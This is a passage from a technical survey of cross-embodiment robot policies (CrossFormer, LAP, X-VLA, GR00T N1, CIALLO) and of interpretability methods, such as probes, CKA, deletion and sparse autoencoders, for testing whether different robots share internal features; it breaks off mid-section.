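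Their policy outputs the 7-number hand command for every robot. The wrist camera points down towards the gripper, so they treat driving forward as moving the hand down. If a vehicle's command is 0.5 forward and 0.1 to the left, it becomes

(0, 0.1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The last four places, for rotation and the gripper, stay at zero. A feature for "the goal is straight ahead" could then change the same output number in the same direction on both an arm and a vehicle.

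Yang and colleagues tested the policy on five tasks using a WidowX arm and its wrist camera, with 20 trials per task. Average success was 51% with manipulation data alone and 71% after they added navigation and driving data. The largest gains were in picking an unfamiliar object out of clutter (20% to 50%) and taking an object from a shelf (30% to 65%). Adding arm data also improved navigation by 5 to 7%, though they acknowledge this could be variation between runs.

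To look for the reason inside the network, they also used the trunk's output to predict how many time steps remained until the goal. On the unfamiliar objects, the fit (R²) rose from 0.703 without navigation data to 0.740 with it, and it also rose slightly on the other two tasks. This fits their hypothesis that driving teaches the policy to judge its position relative to a goal. But the differences are small, the policy had an output trained to predict this distance, and they did not intervene on the activations.

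A test without goal images gives better support. When the policy received a goal image, adding navigation data raised success in the clutter task from 20% to 55%. Without the goal image, when grasping any object counted as a success, success rose only from 40% to 45%. The arm's gain from navigation data therefore seems to depend on comparing the current view with the goal.

Yang and colleagues did not train a version with unaligned actions, so it's unclear how much of the gain depended on the common action format. The navigation images might have improved the arm's visual features even if the vehicles had a separate output head.

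### CrossFormer against the aligned policy

Doshi and colleagues compared this earlier policy with CrossFormer on the LoCoBot and the WidowX. CrossFormer scored about three times as high overall and drove more smoothly. On the WidowX, the earlier policy, which used aligned actions, never succeeded, even though its training data also included Bridge.

The failure on the WidowX probably has more to do with the camera than with the action format. Yang and colleagues had tested their policy with a wrist camera, but Doshi and colleagues used a third-person view. The policy was trained on both views but received only one at a time, and Doshi and colleagues suspect that it underfitted the third-person view. Bridge also made up 5.3% of its training mixture, compared with 17% of CrossFormer's.

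The two policies also differ in their image encoders, heads and losses. The comparison is evidence that a policy can work well without manual alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment does any harm. Testing that would require training the same network on the same data twice, once with separate heads and once with a common format.

The two designs also overlap, since more than half of CrossFormer's training examples come from single arms, which already share one format. They differ mainly in whether arms should share a format with vehicles and other very different robots, and whether researchers should correct differences in coordinate frames by hand.

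### Language-actions on unseen arms

*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) provided stronger evidence that the way a policy represents actions affects transfer between arms. It trained a vision-language model to describe the robot's next movement in words, such as "move forward 5 cm". Software generated these "language-actions" from the recorded hand movements, rounding distances to whole centimetres and angles to whole degrees. At the same time, an action expert learned the precise movement.

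The resulting policy, LAP-3B, controlled three arms that were not in its training data: a Franka with a new gripper and camera position, a YAM with six joints and a Kinova with seven. Each arm did two tasks, such as putting a towel in a basket or pouring from a bowl, with 20 trials per task. Without fine-tuning, LAP-3B averaged over 50% success, about twice the rate of the strongest baseline. The publicly released policies that Zha and colleagues tried never succeeded on the new arms. One of them was X-VLA, which has separate learned prompts for different robots.

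The most informative baselines had the same architecture and training data as LAP-3B, and their action experts also output relative hand movements. In one, the vision-language model learned to predict compressed action codes instead of words, as in π0.5. In another, it learned no actions. Because all three policies used the same command format, Zha and colleagues conclude that a common format alone is not enough for transfer to a new arm.

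Language-actions affect the policy only through training. On the robot, LAP-3B generates actions with only the action expert, whose input is the vision-language model's activations for the images, instruction and robot state, not language-actions. During training, the expert's errors do not change the vision-language model. The better transfer must therefore come from the activations the expert receives, which makes LAP-3B a good place to look for features shared between arms.

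Zha and colleagues first compared the arms using t-SNE, which compresses activations into a two-dimensional plot. In LAP-3B, the new arms overlapped with the training arms, while in the baseline with action codes they overlapped much less. However, the plotted activations came from just before the output, where LAP-3B has to describe only the net movement, so two arms that move forward 5 cm need the same words. The baseline's codes describe the movement in more detail, which could separate the arms even if both policies represented the scene in the same way.

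DROID, which was recorded with Franka arms, made up 85% of the training mixture, and one of the three new robots was also a Franka. The YAM and the Kinova are better evidence of transfer to a different arm, but every test used a single arm.

### From a UR3 to a Flexiv arm

In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the network with even less robot-specific work. Their policy, EASG, is a vision-language model that writes each action as a line of text with a direction, a distance in centimetres, a rotation and a gripper opening. The directions refer to the gripper's axes, which software draws into the wrist camera's image. The prompt explains the axes and gives the measured distance to the nearest surface in front of the gripper. Ordinary robot software then calculates the joint movements.

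A model with 27 billion parameters was fine-tuned on demonstrations from a UR3, an arm with six joints, and then run on a Flexiv arm with seven. The six tasks included folding a T-shirt, opening a laptop and hanging a cup on a peg. Average success was 63.9% on the UR3 and 62.2% on the Flexiv, and on each task the two arms differed by at most one success in 30 trials.

The pretrained model could also do some simpler tasks on the UR3 before any robot training, with an average success rate of 79.4%. The rate fell to 0% when Yi and colleagues removed either the drawn axes or the distance information. A common format evidently helped this model only when the input made clear what the format meant.

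The nearly equal results on the UR3 and the Flexiv may be due more to the interface than to the network. The policy sees the scene from the wrist, where little of the arm is likely to be visible, and it never outputs joint angles. If both arms carried the same gripper and camera, the images would also be almost the same, and the network would share features between the arms because it could hardly tell them apart. WidowX and Franka in CrossFormer are a harder test of feature sharing, because the arm is visible in the workspace image and the trunk could treat each one differently.

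A format based on hand movements also has limits. Yang and colleagues could steer a quadruped's heading but not its leg joints, and they say their format doesn't cover multi-fingered hands either. LAP's language-actions could be extended to two arms by describing each arm's movement in turn, but Zha and colleagues have not tested this. For a body like the Go1, whose policy must set 12 leg joints 20 times a second, CrossFormer's separate head is still more practical.

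## Body-specific projections and prompts in vision-language-action models

The larger policies of 2025 and 2026 usually combine a pretrained vision-language model with a shared transformer that generates movement. Many still have a separate part for each body, which can be small input and output networks, a few learned tokens, or a single vector. These designs differ in where information about the body enters the shared layers, and therefore in which activations can depend on it.

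### GR00T N1: small networks around a shared transformer

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a VLA for single arms, two-arm robots and humanoids. The VLA has 2.2 billion parameters, including 1.34 billion in the vision-language model Eagle-2. A diffusion transformer turns Eagle-2's activations into movement.

Each body has three small networks of its own:

- A state encoder turns the robot's readings into a vector of the shared width.
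- An action encoder does the same for each action in a chunk of 16 while the chunk is still noisy.
- An action decoder turns the transformer's final action tokens into commands.

The camera images take the same route for every body, whereas HPT has a separate vision stem for each dataset.

GR00T N1 needs an action encoder because the shared transformer itself removes the noise, using a method called flow matching. Training mixes a recorded chunk A with random noise ε,

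A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

and teaches the network to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded chunk, A − ε. (The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, but its rule for generating actions only works with this one.) On the robot, the policy starts from noise and takes four steps, each adding a quarter of the predicted direction. For example, if one number starts at 1.0 and the correct command is 0.2, perfect predictions of −0.8 take it through 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.2.

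Octo runs its trunk once per action chunk and repeats only its small head. GR00T N1 runs its shared transformer four times per chunk, so the transformer's activations depend on the noise and the denoising step. Researchers comparing these activations between two robots should therefore use the same step for both. They may need to average over many noise samples, because robots with different numbers of commands cannot start from identical noise.

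The diffusion transformer alternates between self-attention, in which the state and action tokens attend to one another, and cross-attention, in which they attend to the vision-language model's tokens. As with Octo's readout token, no information flows back to the vision-language model, so its activations don't depend on which body's encoders and decoder are in use. The diffusion transformer receives activations from layer 12 of the language model because NVIDIA found that a middle layer gave faster inference and a higher success rate than the last one.

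NVIDIA kept the weights of GR00T N1's language model frozen throughout robot training but trained the image encoder. The language layers therefore learned no new features from robot data. If the model learned features specific to one body, it must have learned them in the image encoder, the diffusion transformer or the small networks.

NVIDIA also trained GR00T N1 on videos of people, which contain no robot commands. A separate network summarised the change between two video frames as a "latent action", and GR00T N1 learned to predict these latent actions as if they were the commands of another body. NVIDIA used the robot recordings twice, once with their real commands and once with latent actions. Comparing the two could be a useful control, because the scene and robot are the same and only the output format differs. If the transformer's activations differ as much between the two formats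 as between two robots, the format may explain much of the difference between the robots.

After pretraining, NVIDIA fine-tunes GR00T N1 separately for each body, so two deployed robots may no longer have the same trunk weights. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) argues that designs with body-specific heads require fine-tuning a new head for each new kind of robot, and instead proposes a single diffusion head for all of them.

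### X-VLA: a learned prompt for each data source

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *X-VLA* that separate output heads act too late in the network and ignore differences in cameras, surroundings and tasks. This criticism applies more to models with only separate heads than to GR00T N1, whose state and action encoders come before the shared transformer.

X-VLA learns a soft prompt for each data source. A soft prompt is a set of vectors that the network receives along with its other tokens. The vectors start random, and training adjusts them like any other weights, so they need not correspond to words.

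In X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language model, Florence-Large, processes the main camera image and the instruction, while wrist images go only through its image encoder. A linear projection specific to the data source turns the robot's readings and the noisy actions into tokens. These tokens, the image and instruction tokens, and the prompt enter a trunk of 24 ordinary transformer layers. A second source-specific projection converts the final action tokens into commands, so X-VLA still has a small stem and head for each data source.

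The prompts and projections make up only 0.04% of X-VLA's parameters, about 360,000 out of 0.9 billion. Robots could still share a smaller fraction of features than of parameters. Every token can attend to the prompt, so the prompt could switch trunk units on or off for each source, much as a constant added by an HPT stem could.

X-VLA also lacks Octo's one-way mask, so its image tokens can attend to the prompt and the noisy actions. As a result, the same image can produce different activations for two robots from the trunk's first layer onwards. Only the activations in Florence, which comes before the trunk, are independent of the prompt.

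Zheng and colleagues also aligned the commands. Each arm's action has ten numbers: three for the hand's position, six for its rotation and one for the gripper. Using six numbers for rotation avoids the sudden jump that an angle makes between 359° and 0°. Each chunk has 30 points covering the next four seconds, so plans for different robots span the same time, unlike in CrossFormer.

### How much the prompts helped

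Zheng and colleagues pretrained X-VLA on 290,000 episodes from seven hardware setups with five types of arm. To measure the effect of each design choice, they added the changes one after another, then fine-tuned the policy and tested it on a simulated WidowX, an arm missing from the pretraining data:

| Change, added to those above | Prediction error in pretraining | Success on the WidowX |
|---|---|---|
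| Starting model, no pretraining | – | 4.1% |
| Adjusted learning rates | – | 39.6% |
| Pretraining on all sources | 0.11 | 25.0% |
| Aligned actions, sparser targets, balanced sampling | 0.077 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary transformer in place of a diffusion transformer | 0.071 | 47.9% |
| Separate encoding of main and wrist cameras, and other input changes | 0.053 | 64.6% |
| Soft prompts | 0.041 | 73.8% |
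| Larger model | 0.032 | 89.6% |
| Training the new prompt before the whole network | 0.032 | 95.8% |

Simply pooling the sources for pretraining made the policy worse than no pretraining. Adding soft prompts later reduced the prediction error by 23% and raised success by 9.2 percentage points. The gain was substantial but smaller than those from the input changes and the larger model. Adding the prompts at another point in the sequence might have changed how much they helped.

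The success rate is better evidence of sharing than the prediction error. Prompts could lower the error just by letting the trunk treat each source separately. But the WidowX was new, and a policy fine-tuned on one robot has no other bodies to distinguish, so the gain in success rate suggests that pretraining with prompts gave the trunk more useful general features. This fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation that the prompts absorb what is peculiar to each source.

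Zheng and colleagues also compared soft prompts with separate output projections, HPT-style input projections, and written descriptions of the hardware, using the same training recipe for each. Training was most stable with soft prompts. They think the HPT-style projections disturbed the features of the pretrained vision-language model. The original HPT trunk was not a pretrained vision-language model, so this result is not strong evidence against HPT's design.

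### What the prompts encode

Each prompt belongs to a data source, so it can encode the laboratory, the camera or the usual tasks as well as the robot. In a t-SNE plot, the prompts formed clusters that matched the hardware setups, but the prompts for two DROID setups were mixed together. Both setups used the same Franka recordings, one with the left camera as the main view and the other with the right.

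Zheng and colleagues see this as a sign that the prompts capture similarities between bodies. It shows that training gives similar prompts to similar sources. But the two DROID setups shared their rooms and tasks as well as their arm, so the plot can't show which of these made the prompts similar.

A transfer test that adapted X-VLA to the WidowX with three kinds of prompt gives more direct evidence. With a frozen random prompt, the model learned slowly and its final performance was poor. A frozen prompt from another single-arm robot, such as the UR5, helped early on but limited the final success rate. A prompt trained for the WidowX did best.

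The UR5 prompt may have helped because the two arms are similar, or because the trunk works better with any prompt used in pretraining. Testing a prompt from a two-arm robot could help separate these explanations. If that prompt helped just as much, similarity between the bodies would probably not be the reason.

Adapting X-VLA to a new robot can also require few trainable weights. With 9 million trainable parameters, about 1% of the model, it reached 93% success on the LIBERO benchmark of simulated tasks and 54% on the WidowX. The fully fine-tuned π0 reached 94% and 56%. Many of the pretrained features were evidently useful for these tasks, but the trunk was not completely frozen, because some of the trained parameters made small changes to its computations.

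### Padded vectors and tagged joints

Another way to handle different robots is to give them all one long vector with a fixed place for each quantity, and fill the unused places with zeros. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation*, use 37 numbers for actions and 74 for the robot's state. They trained one policy on a simulated arm from LIBERO, a simulated GR1 humanoid and a real Franka arm:

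| Positions in the action vector | LIBERO arm | GR1 humanoid | Real Franka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 0 | Left arm | 0 |
| 7–13 | Hand movement and gripper | Right arm | 0 |
| 14–28 | 0 | Hands and waist | 0 |
| 29–36 | 0 | 0 | Joint angles and gripper |

A weakness of this format is that the vector identifies a joint only by its index. If a linear layer reads a padded vector x, it computes

x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

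where each w is a learned vector. The network can tell one quantity from another only by which w multiplies it. Nothing in the input indicates that position 9 belongs to an elbow, or that another robot's elbow is at position 31.

In Jing and colleagues' layout, the LIBERO arm's hand movements share positions 7 to 13 with the humanoid's right-arm commands. The LIBERO arm is a simulated Franka Panda, but it shares no positions with the real Franka in either the action or the state vector, because the two arms' recordings use different quantities.

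Jing and colleagues also feed X-VLA-style prompts into their vision-language model to help it distinguish the datasets. All the policies they compared, including their retrained versions of GR00T and π0.5, had such prompts, so the experiments don't show how much the prompts contributed.

Tags can replace the fixed positions. Choo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIALLO*, turn each number in an action into its own token:

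token = W × value + time code + axis tag + arm tag

The weights W are the same for every number. The axis tag identifies the kind of command, such as a hand coordinate, a joint or a gripper, and the arm tag identifies the arm. A robot with 14 commands has more tokens than one with 7, and the order of the numbers no longer matters.

Such tags could let a network treat two robots' grippers alike even when the grippers appear at different places in the recordings. However, the tags are learned labels and do not directly specify limb lengths or the directions in which joints turn. A new robot also needs newly fitted tags.

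### CIALLO: a vector for each body

CIALLO is an action codec, a network that compresses a short sequence of commands and then reconstructs it. The compressed form, called an intent, has two tokens of 512 numbers each. The goal is for similar movements to have similar intents on different robots. An action encoder computes an intent from the commands, a vision encoder computes one from the images before and after the movement, and a text encoder computes one from the instruction and the current image. The same decoder turns all three kinds of intent into commands.

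Each robot has a learned vector E of 128 numbers, which enters inside the action encoder, the vision encoder and the decoder. If x is a layer's normalised activation, the network changes it to

x ⊙ (1 + γ(E)) + β(E)

where γ and β are learned functions of E, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number. The vector can therefore strengthen, weaken or shift each coordinate of the activation. If γ is −1 for a coordinate, for example, that coordinate no longer depends on x. The text encoder doesn't receive E.

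Training encourages the three encoders to produce similar intents for the same recorded movement. The loss treats every other example in the batch as a mismatch, even one where another robot makes the same movement. It therefore doesn't directly encourage similar intents across robots, and can even push them apart. Any agreement across robots has to come from similar images and instructions, and from the shared weights.

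Choo and colleagues pretrained the codec on 125,434 episodes from eight bodies. In a t-SNE plot, the intents of the five two-arm robots from one simulator overlapped broadly, while those of the Panda, the WidowX and Google's robot were more distinct. The five two-arm robots also shared tasks and had similar surroundings, and the researchers acknowledge that the plot doesn't establish that intents are independent of the body.

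### Giving the codec the wrong body vector

To test whether the codec uses E, Choo and colleagues took 2,048 held-out samples and replaced each robot's vector with another's. They left the images, commands, timing, robot readings and tags unchanged, and measured the mean absolute error of the reconstructed commands, which they had scaled to between −1 and 1:

| Intent computed from | Correct vector | Wrong in encoder | Wrong in decoder | Wrong in both |
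|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Images | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.201 | 0.215 |
| Instruction and current image | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.207 | 0.207 |

The decoder depends on the vector. Giving it the wrong one raised the error for intents computed from actions to about 25 times its normal value. Giving the action encoder the wrong vector raised the error about sixfold, while giving it to the vision encoder raised the error by only 18%. The text encoder doesn't receive the vector, so its result could not change.

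The encoder and decoder need more than a shared vector E. The vector also has to suit the robot whose commands they process. In the last column, both modules received the same wrong vector, and for intents computed from actions, the reconstruction error was more than 21 times as large as with the correct one. If E only selected a code that the two modules had to agree on, the reconstruction should have stayed nearly intact.

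The test shows that the codec uses E, but it doesn't show what E encodes. If each robot had a fixed random code instead, the decoder could learn a separate mapping to commands for each code, and a wrong code would select the wrong mapping. The error would rise even though the codes contained no information about arm lengths, joints or grippers.

E could also encode how a laboratory recorded its data. A scaled command of 1 in the first coordinate means 0.05 on the WidowX and 0.3 on Google's robot, and their recordings run at 5 and 3 commands a second, respectively. The data for each of the eight robots comes from only one source, so the vector may identify the source as much as the body. Some swaps also paired a vector with timing or a command format it had never appeared with in training, which may have added to the error.

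Choo and colleagues interpret the small effect on the vision encoder as support for their hypothesis that changes in the scene provide cues that different robots can share. But the robot also appears in the images, so the encoder might identify the body from them and process each body differently. E would then add little.

A better test of what E encodes would be to change E gradually. If moving it in one direction made the decoder behave as though the arm were longer, and the same direction worked for several robots, E would probably represent arm length. Reporting errors for each pair of robots would also help, because vectors that describe bodies should cause smaller errors when the bodies are similar.

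### Fitting a vector for a new robot

To use CIALLO on a new robot, Choo and colleagues make one recording of at most 10 seconds. They fit a new E and new tags to it, about 174,000 parameters in total, which takes around 30 minutes with all the shared weights frozen. They then train a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to predict intents from 20 demonstrations per task, with the codec still frozen.

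They tested this on two real arms, an SO-101 and a Piper, with three tasks each and 20 trials per task. Average success was 76.7%, compared with 70.0% for a fully fine-tuned π0. The difference is 8 successes in 120 trials and comes entirely from one task, picking up a screwdriver and striking a wooden percussion instrument with it. Pretraining had included a simulated two-arm Piper, so the SO-101 is the better test of a new body. On that arm, average success was 78.3%, compared with 68.3% for π0.

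The frozen codec could evidently represent a new robot's movements well enough for these tasks, which is good evidence that a new body can reuse the codec's features. But Qwen3.5-4B was trained on the new robot's own demonstrations, and Choo and colleagues have not pretrained a general policy that predicts intents for many robots, so we can infer little from this result about shared features in the part that interprets the scene.

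Pretraining the codec on more bodies also improved how well it reconstructed actions for the original ones. With the number of training steps fixed, the reconstruction error for the Panda's actions fell from 0.081 with three bodies to 0.034 with five and 0.014 with eight. The data for the added robots also included new tasks and demonstrations, so the variety of bodies may not be the only reason for the improvement.

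### Separate weights, learned labels and physical descriptions

A policy can receive information about its body through separate weights, a learned label or a physical description. These are the main differences:

| | Separate weights | Learned prompt or vector | Physical description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | GR00T N1 | X-VLA, CIALLO | Hardware text tested by Zheng and colleagues |
| Where body information enters | State and action encoders, and action decoder | Extra trunk tokens in X-VLA; inside encoder and decoder layers in CIALLO | Text input of the vision-language model |
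| Whether it can alter every trunk layer | Yes, through the state and action tokens, but not the vision-language model | Yes in X-VLA; in CIALLO, only the codec receives it | Yes, through the text tokens |
| What an unseen robot needs | New encoders and decoder, trained on its data | New prompt or vector, fitted to its data | A description that the trained network can interpret |

A policy with separate weights only at the output is different, because its body-specific head can't alter any trunk layer during a prediction.

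In principle, only a physical description could work for a new robot without any data from it, which is the appeal of the robot description files that Wang and colleagues suggested for HPT. But a network trained on seven hardware setups could use their descriptions only as labels. If the training data contained a 60 cm arm and a 90 cm arm, the network could memorise how to control each without learning how length affects movement. A description of a 75 cm arm would then be of little use. Zheng and colleagues also object that people have to write the descriptions carefully, which makes the method hard to extend to many robots.

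Zha and colleagues question whether a policy needs explicit information about its body. LAP-3B has no body prompt and no separate training stage for each body, and they attribute its transfer to new arms to large-scale pretraining with descriptions of movement in words. X-VLA failed on those arms, but it had no trained prompt for them, and its intended procedure starts by fitting one. The comparison therefore shows that LAP-3B works better than X-VLA when there are no data from the new robot, but not that prompts are unhelpful when such data are available.

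## How to test whether two robots share a feature

The statement that two robots share a feature can mean three things:

- *Shared weights*: the same trunk weights process both robots' tokens.
- *Shared direction*: the same direction in activation space carries the same quantity on both robots, such as the distance from the gripper to a cup.
- *Shared effect*: changing the activations along that direction changes both robots' behaviour in the same way.

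Robots that use the same trunk share its weights by design, so only shared directions and shared effects need testing. Neither implies the other. A failure alarm only reads activations, so reusing one on a new robot requires a shared direction, while reusing a correction requires a shared effect.

### Two robots and a trunk with two numbers

Suppose a trunk's activation consists of just two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the trunk passes its input through unchanged. Robots A and B must both output x, the distance that the hand should move to the left, which varies evenly between −1 and 1. A's stem writes x on the first axis, so the activation is (x, 0), and A's head outputs h₁. B has its own stem and head, which could work in any of these ways:

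| Arrangement | B's stem writes | B's head outputs | A's probe reads on B | B's output after deleting A's axis | Change in B's output after adding 0.5 along A's axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate axes | (0, x) | h₂ | 0 | x | 0 |
| Shared axis | (x, 0) | h₁ | x | 0 | +0.5 |
| Reversed axis | (−x, 0) | −h₁ | −x | 0 | −0.5 |

All three arrangements have zero loss, so the training objective gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

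Deleting robot A's axis stops robot B from working whether B uses that axis in the same direction as A or in the opposite direction. The deletion test therefore shows that both robots depend on the axis, but not that they use it the same way. If B uses it in reverse, a correction that moves A's hand 0.5 to the left would move B's hand 0.5 to the right.

Some robots share a head, as the WidowX and the Franka do in CrossFormer. Suppose A and B share a linear head that outputs w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. A's activation is (x, 0), so w₁ must be 1 for the head to output x. On the reversed axis, B would then output −x instead of x, so a shared head rules out this arrangement. Separate axes are still possible, because the head works for both robots if w₂ is also 1.

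A shared head also changes the result of steering. Even when A and B encode x on separate axes, adding 0.5 along A's axis now raises B's output by 0.5. A's probe still reads 0 on B, and deleting A's axis still leaves B's output at x. Steering just before a shared head is therefore weak evidence of a shared feature, as with CrossFormer's single arms.

The reversed axis is impossible for any deterministic head that receives only h₁ and h₂. If x is 0.5 on A and −0.5 on B, both activations are (0.5, 0), so the head must output the same command for both. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) makes a similar argument about robots and people. If both produced the same activation for the same scene, a shared decoder would have to output the same movement for both, even though they move differently. The paper's policy therefore has separate encoders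 and decoders for each body.

A nonlinear head could still reverse the sign if the trunk had a third number that identified the robot. CrossFormer's linear head can't do this, but its later trunk layers could, because they are nonlinear. So the WidowX and the Franka could use reversed axes at a middle layer even though they share a head.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) argues that separate heads hide any action structure that robots share. Its policy, VLAct, has a single head. All robots use the same entries in the action vector for the gripper, but arms with incompatible joints use separate entries. If the head is linear, two robots can't represent "close the gripper" with opposite directions in the activations just before the head, but two robots with incompatible arms could do so for an arm movement.

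### Predicting the effect of an edit

For a small edit δ to the trunk activation hₖ of robot *k*, the action changes by approximately

Δaₖ ≈ Hₖ T(hₖ) δ

T(hₖ) is the Jacobian of the trunk layers that come after the edit, and Hₖ is the Jacobian of the robot's head. A Jacobian is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. If the edit affects one of CrossFormer's readout tokens, δ has 512 numbers, T is 512 × 512, and Hₖ is the head's weight array W.

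In the two-number example, T leaves δ = (0.5, 0) unchanged. If the slopes of B's head are (0, 1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0), the effect on B is 0, +0.5 or −0.5 respectively, as in the table. Predicting the effect on B therefore requires knowing B's head, even if the rest of the computation is the same as on A.

It also requires B's current state, because the slopes in T depend on the activation. Suppose a later unit computes

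max(0, h₁ + m − 1)

where h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and m marks the robot, with m = 1 on A and m = 0 on B. On A the unit outputs h₁, so an edit to h₁ passes through in full. On B, h₁ − 1 is never above zero, so the unit stays off and a small edit has no effect. Both robots can represent the same quantity along h₁ and use the same head, yet the edit works only on A.

The slopes also change during an episode. A unit that triggers the gripper may respond to an edit just before a grasp but not while the arm is still far from the object. So the effect measured on robot A during a grasp doesn't predict the effect on robot B during an approach.

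A researcher who has studied only A could predict the effect on B by combining B's head with A's slopes:

Δa_B ≈ H_B T(h_A) δ

This accounts for the difference between the heads, so a failed prediction suggests that the cause is in the trunk. Calculating T(h_B) from recordings of B would give a better prediction, but its success would only confirm the calculation, not show that a finding on A carries over to B.

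The formula is accurate only for small edits, because larger ones can switch units on or off. For larger edits, researchers can run the network on recorded observations with and without the edit, using the same noise in both runs if the policy generates actions by diffusion. To predict a movement in centimetres, they must also convert the output to each robot's scale. Measuring the effect over a whole episode requires running the robot or a simulator.

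### Similarity indices such as CKA

A similarity index compares two sets of activations and gives a single number. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used index, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X contain A's activations in n scenes, with one row per scene, and let Y contain B's activations in the same scenes. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

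‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The rows must correspond, so both robots have to face the same n situations.

CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and does not change when either set of activations is rotated, mirrored or uniformly rescaled. This is useful for comparing separately trained networks, whose axes need not line up. But two robots in one trunk use the same later weights, so the axes matter. In the two-number example, CKA is 1 for all three arrangements. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that a rotated copy of a network's activations can match the original perfectly on a rotation-invariant index even though the network's task performance changes greatly.

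When two robots share a trunk, researchers could instead calculate the cosine between their matched activations, X and Y. They would multiply corresponding entries, add the products, and divide by ‖X‖ ‖Y‖. The result is 0 if the robots use separate axes, 1 if they share an axis, and −1 if they use the same axis in opposite directions.

Both indices mostly reflect the directions with the largest variance. Suppose one direction represents the layout of the scene and has a variance of 100, while another represents whether to close the gripper and has a variance of 1. If the robots agree perfectly on the layout but their gripper values are unrelated, CKA is 100² / (100² + 1²), or 0.9999. The score is nearly perfect even though the robots don't share the gripper feature.

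This weakness also appears in real networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA failed to detect changes outside the ten directions with the largest variance. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a test in which CKA stayed high after researchers removed enough directions to lower accuracy by over 15 percent.

CKA can also be low even when the differences in activations don't affect the network's behavior. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) started with two identical sets of activations and proved that shifting some of the points in one set far enough can sharply reduce their CKA. In a large dataset, shifting a single point is enough. The shift doesn't affect later layers if their weights are orthogonal to its direction. For example, robot B's activations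 might jump along such a direction whenever its gripper closes, which would lower CKA without changing its actions.

The result also needs a baseline. For unrelated random activations of width p recorded over n scenes, linear CKA is about p / (n + p), which is 0.51 when p is 512 and n is 500. In *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion* (2026), which applies CKA to network weights, two random matrices score around 0.5. Researchers can estimate the baseline for their own data by shuffling the rows of Y and recalculating CKA.

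Model stitching tests function more directly. It feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another, usually through a small fitted map, and checks whether the second network still does its task. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that CKA can differ considerably from the similarity measured this way. But a fitted map could rotate different directions into alignment or flip a reversed one, so successful stitching between two robots doesn't show that they share a direction.

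CKA can help researchers choose which layers to examine, but it can't show whether robots share a particular feature.

### Moving a probe from one robot to the other

Researchers can test for a shared direction by fitting a probe w·h + b on robot A and applying it to robot B without refitting. Neuroscientists use the same idea when they measure cross-condition generalisation performance, which is a decoder's performance on conditions missing from its training data. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* uses this measure to test whether a representation is abstract.

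In the two-number example, A's probe has an R² of 0 on B when the robots use separate axes, 1 when they share an axis, and −3 when B's axis is reversed. The last value is negative because the probe's errors are twice as large as those from always guessing the average.

A reversed axis seems to occur in the brain too. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* trained a classifier on neural activity to tell whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right, then tested it on the positions of two prey in the task. Accuracy was 0.73 for the prey the person had chosen and 0.32 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. The paper interprets the lower value as an inverted axis. Reporting a similar result on robots only as a failed transfer would hide the fact that the information was present with the opposite sign.

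A probe's offset can also be wrong. If B's stem adds a constant along the probe's direction, the probe might read 3 cm too high at every step. The two robots would still share the direction, but an alarm set for 2 cm would go off at the wrong distance. Researchers should report the slope and offset of the probe's readings against the true values, as well as R².

A probe fitted on A may fail on B even when the robots share a direction. Suppose A always approaches cups from above, so the gripper's height predicts its distance from the cup. The probe may then use height as well as distance. If it does, it will misread the distance when B approaches from the side. More varied recordings of A would make this less likely. Fitting a new probe on B would show whether B represents distance at all.

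A probe that works on both robots may still be reading information from earlier processing that later layers never use, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found such a case in the final layer of image transformers that count objects, where the object tokens contained an accurate count but had no causal influence on the answer. It also found the reverse in the middle layers, where the object tokens influenced the answer although probes could read the count only weakly.

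Deletion tests whether the policy needs the information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties from a language model's activations and measured how its performance changed. For a direction u of length 1, a robot version could replace each activation with

h − (u·h − cₖ) u

where cₖ is the average of u·h on robot *k*. Using the robot's own average prevents the deletion from also removing a constant that the stem adds. Otherwise, the edit could shift B's activations much further than A's and disrupt B for that reason alone.

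A deletion has to remove all the targeted information and leave unrelated information intact, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) explains. If B represents distance along two directions, deleting one may have no effect because B can still get the distance from the other. If the deleted direction also represents the arm's height, a failed grasp doesn't show that B needed the distance.

### One SAE dictionary for several robots

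Separately trained SAEs have separate dictionaries, so feature 12 in one has no particular relation to feature 12 in another. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) trained separate SAEs for each of seven robot policies and compared the features' statistics, such as how many episodes a feature was active in, but not their directions.

When two robots share a trunk, their activations lie in the same space and can be compared more closely. Researchers can train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on equal amounts of data from both robots, then check when each feature is active on each robot. A feature that has the same meaning on both is evidence of a shared direction.

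Activity alone isn't enough to show that two robots share a feature, as the reversed axis shows. An SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, so it would need one feature for positive values of h₁ and another for negative values. Each feature would be active as often on A as on B, but the one that means "move left" on A would mean "move right" on B.

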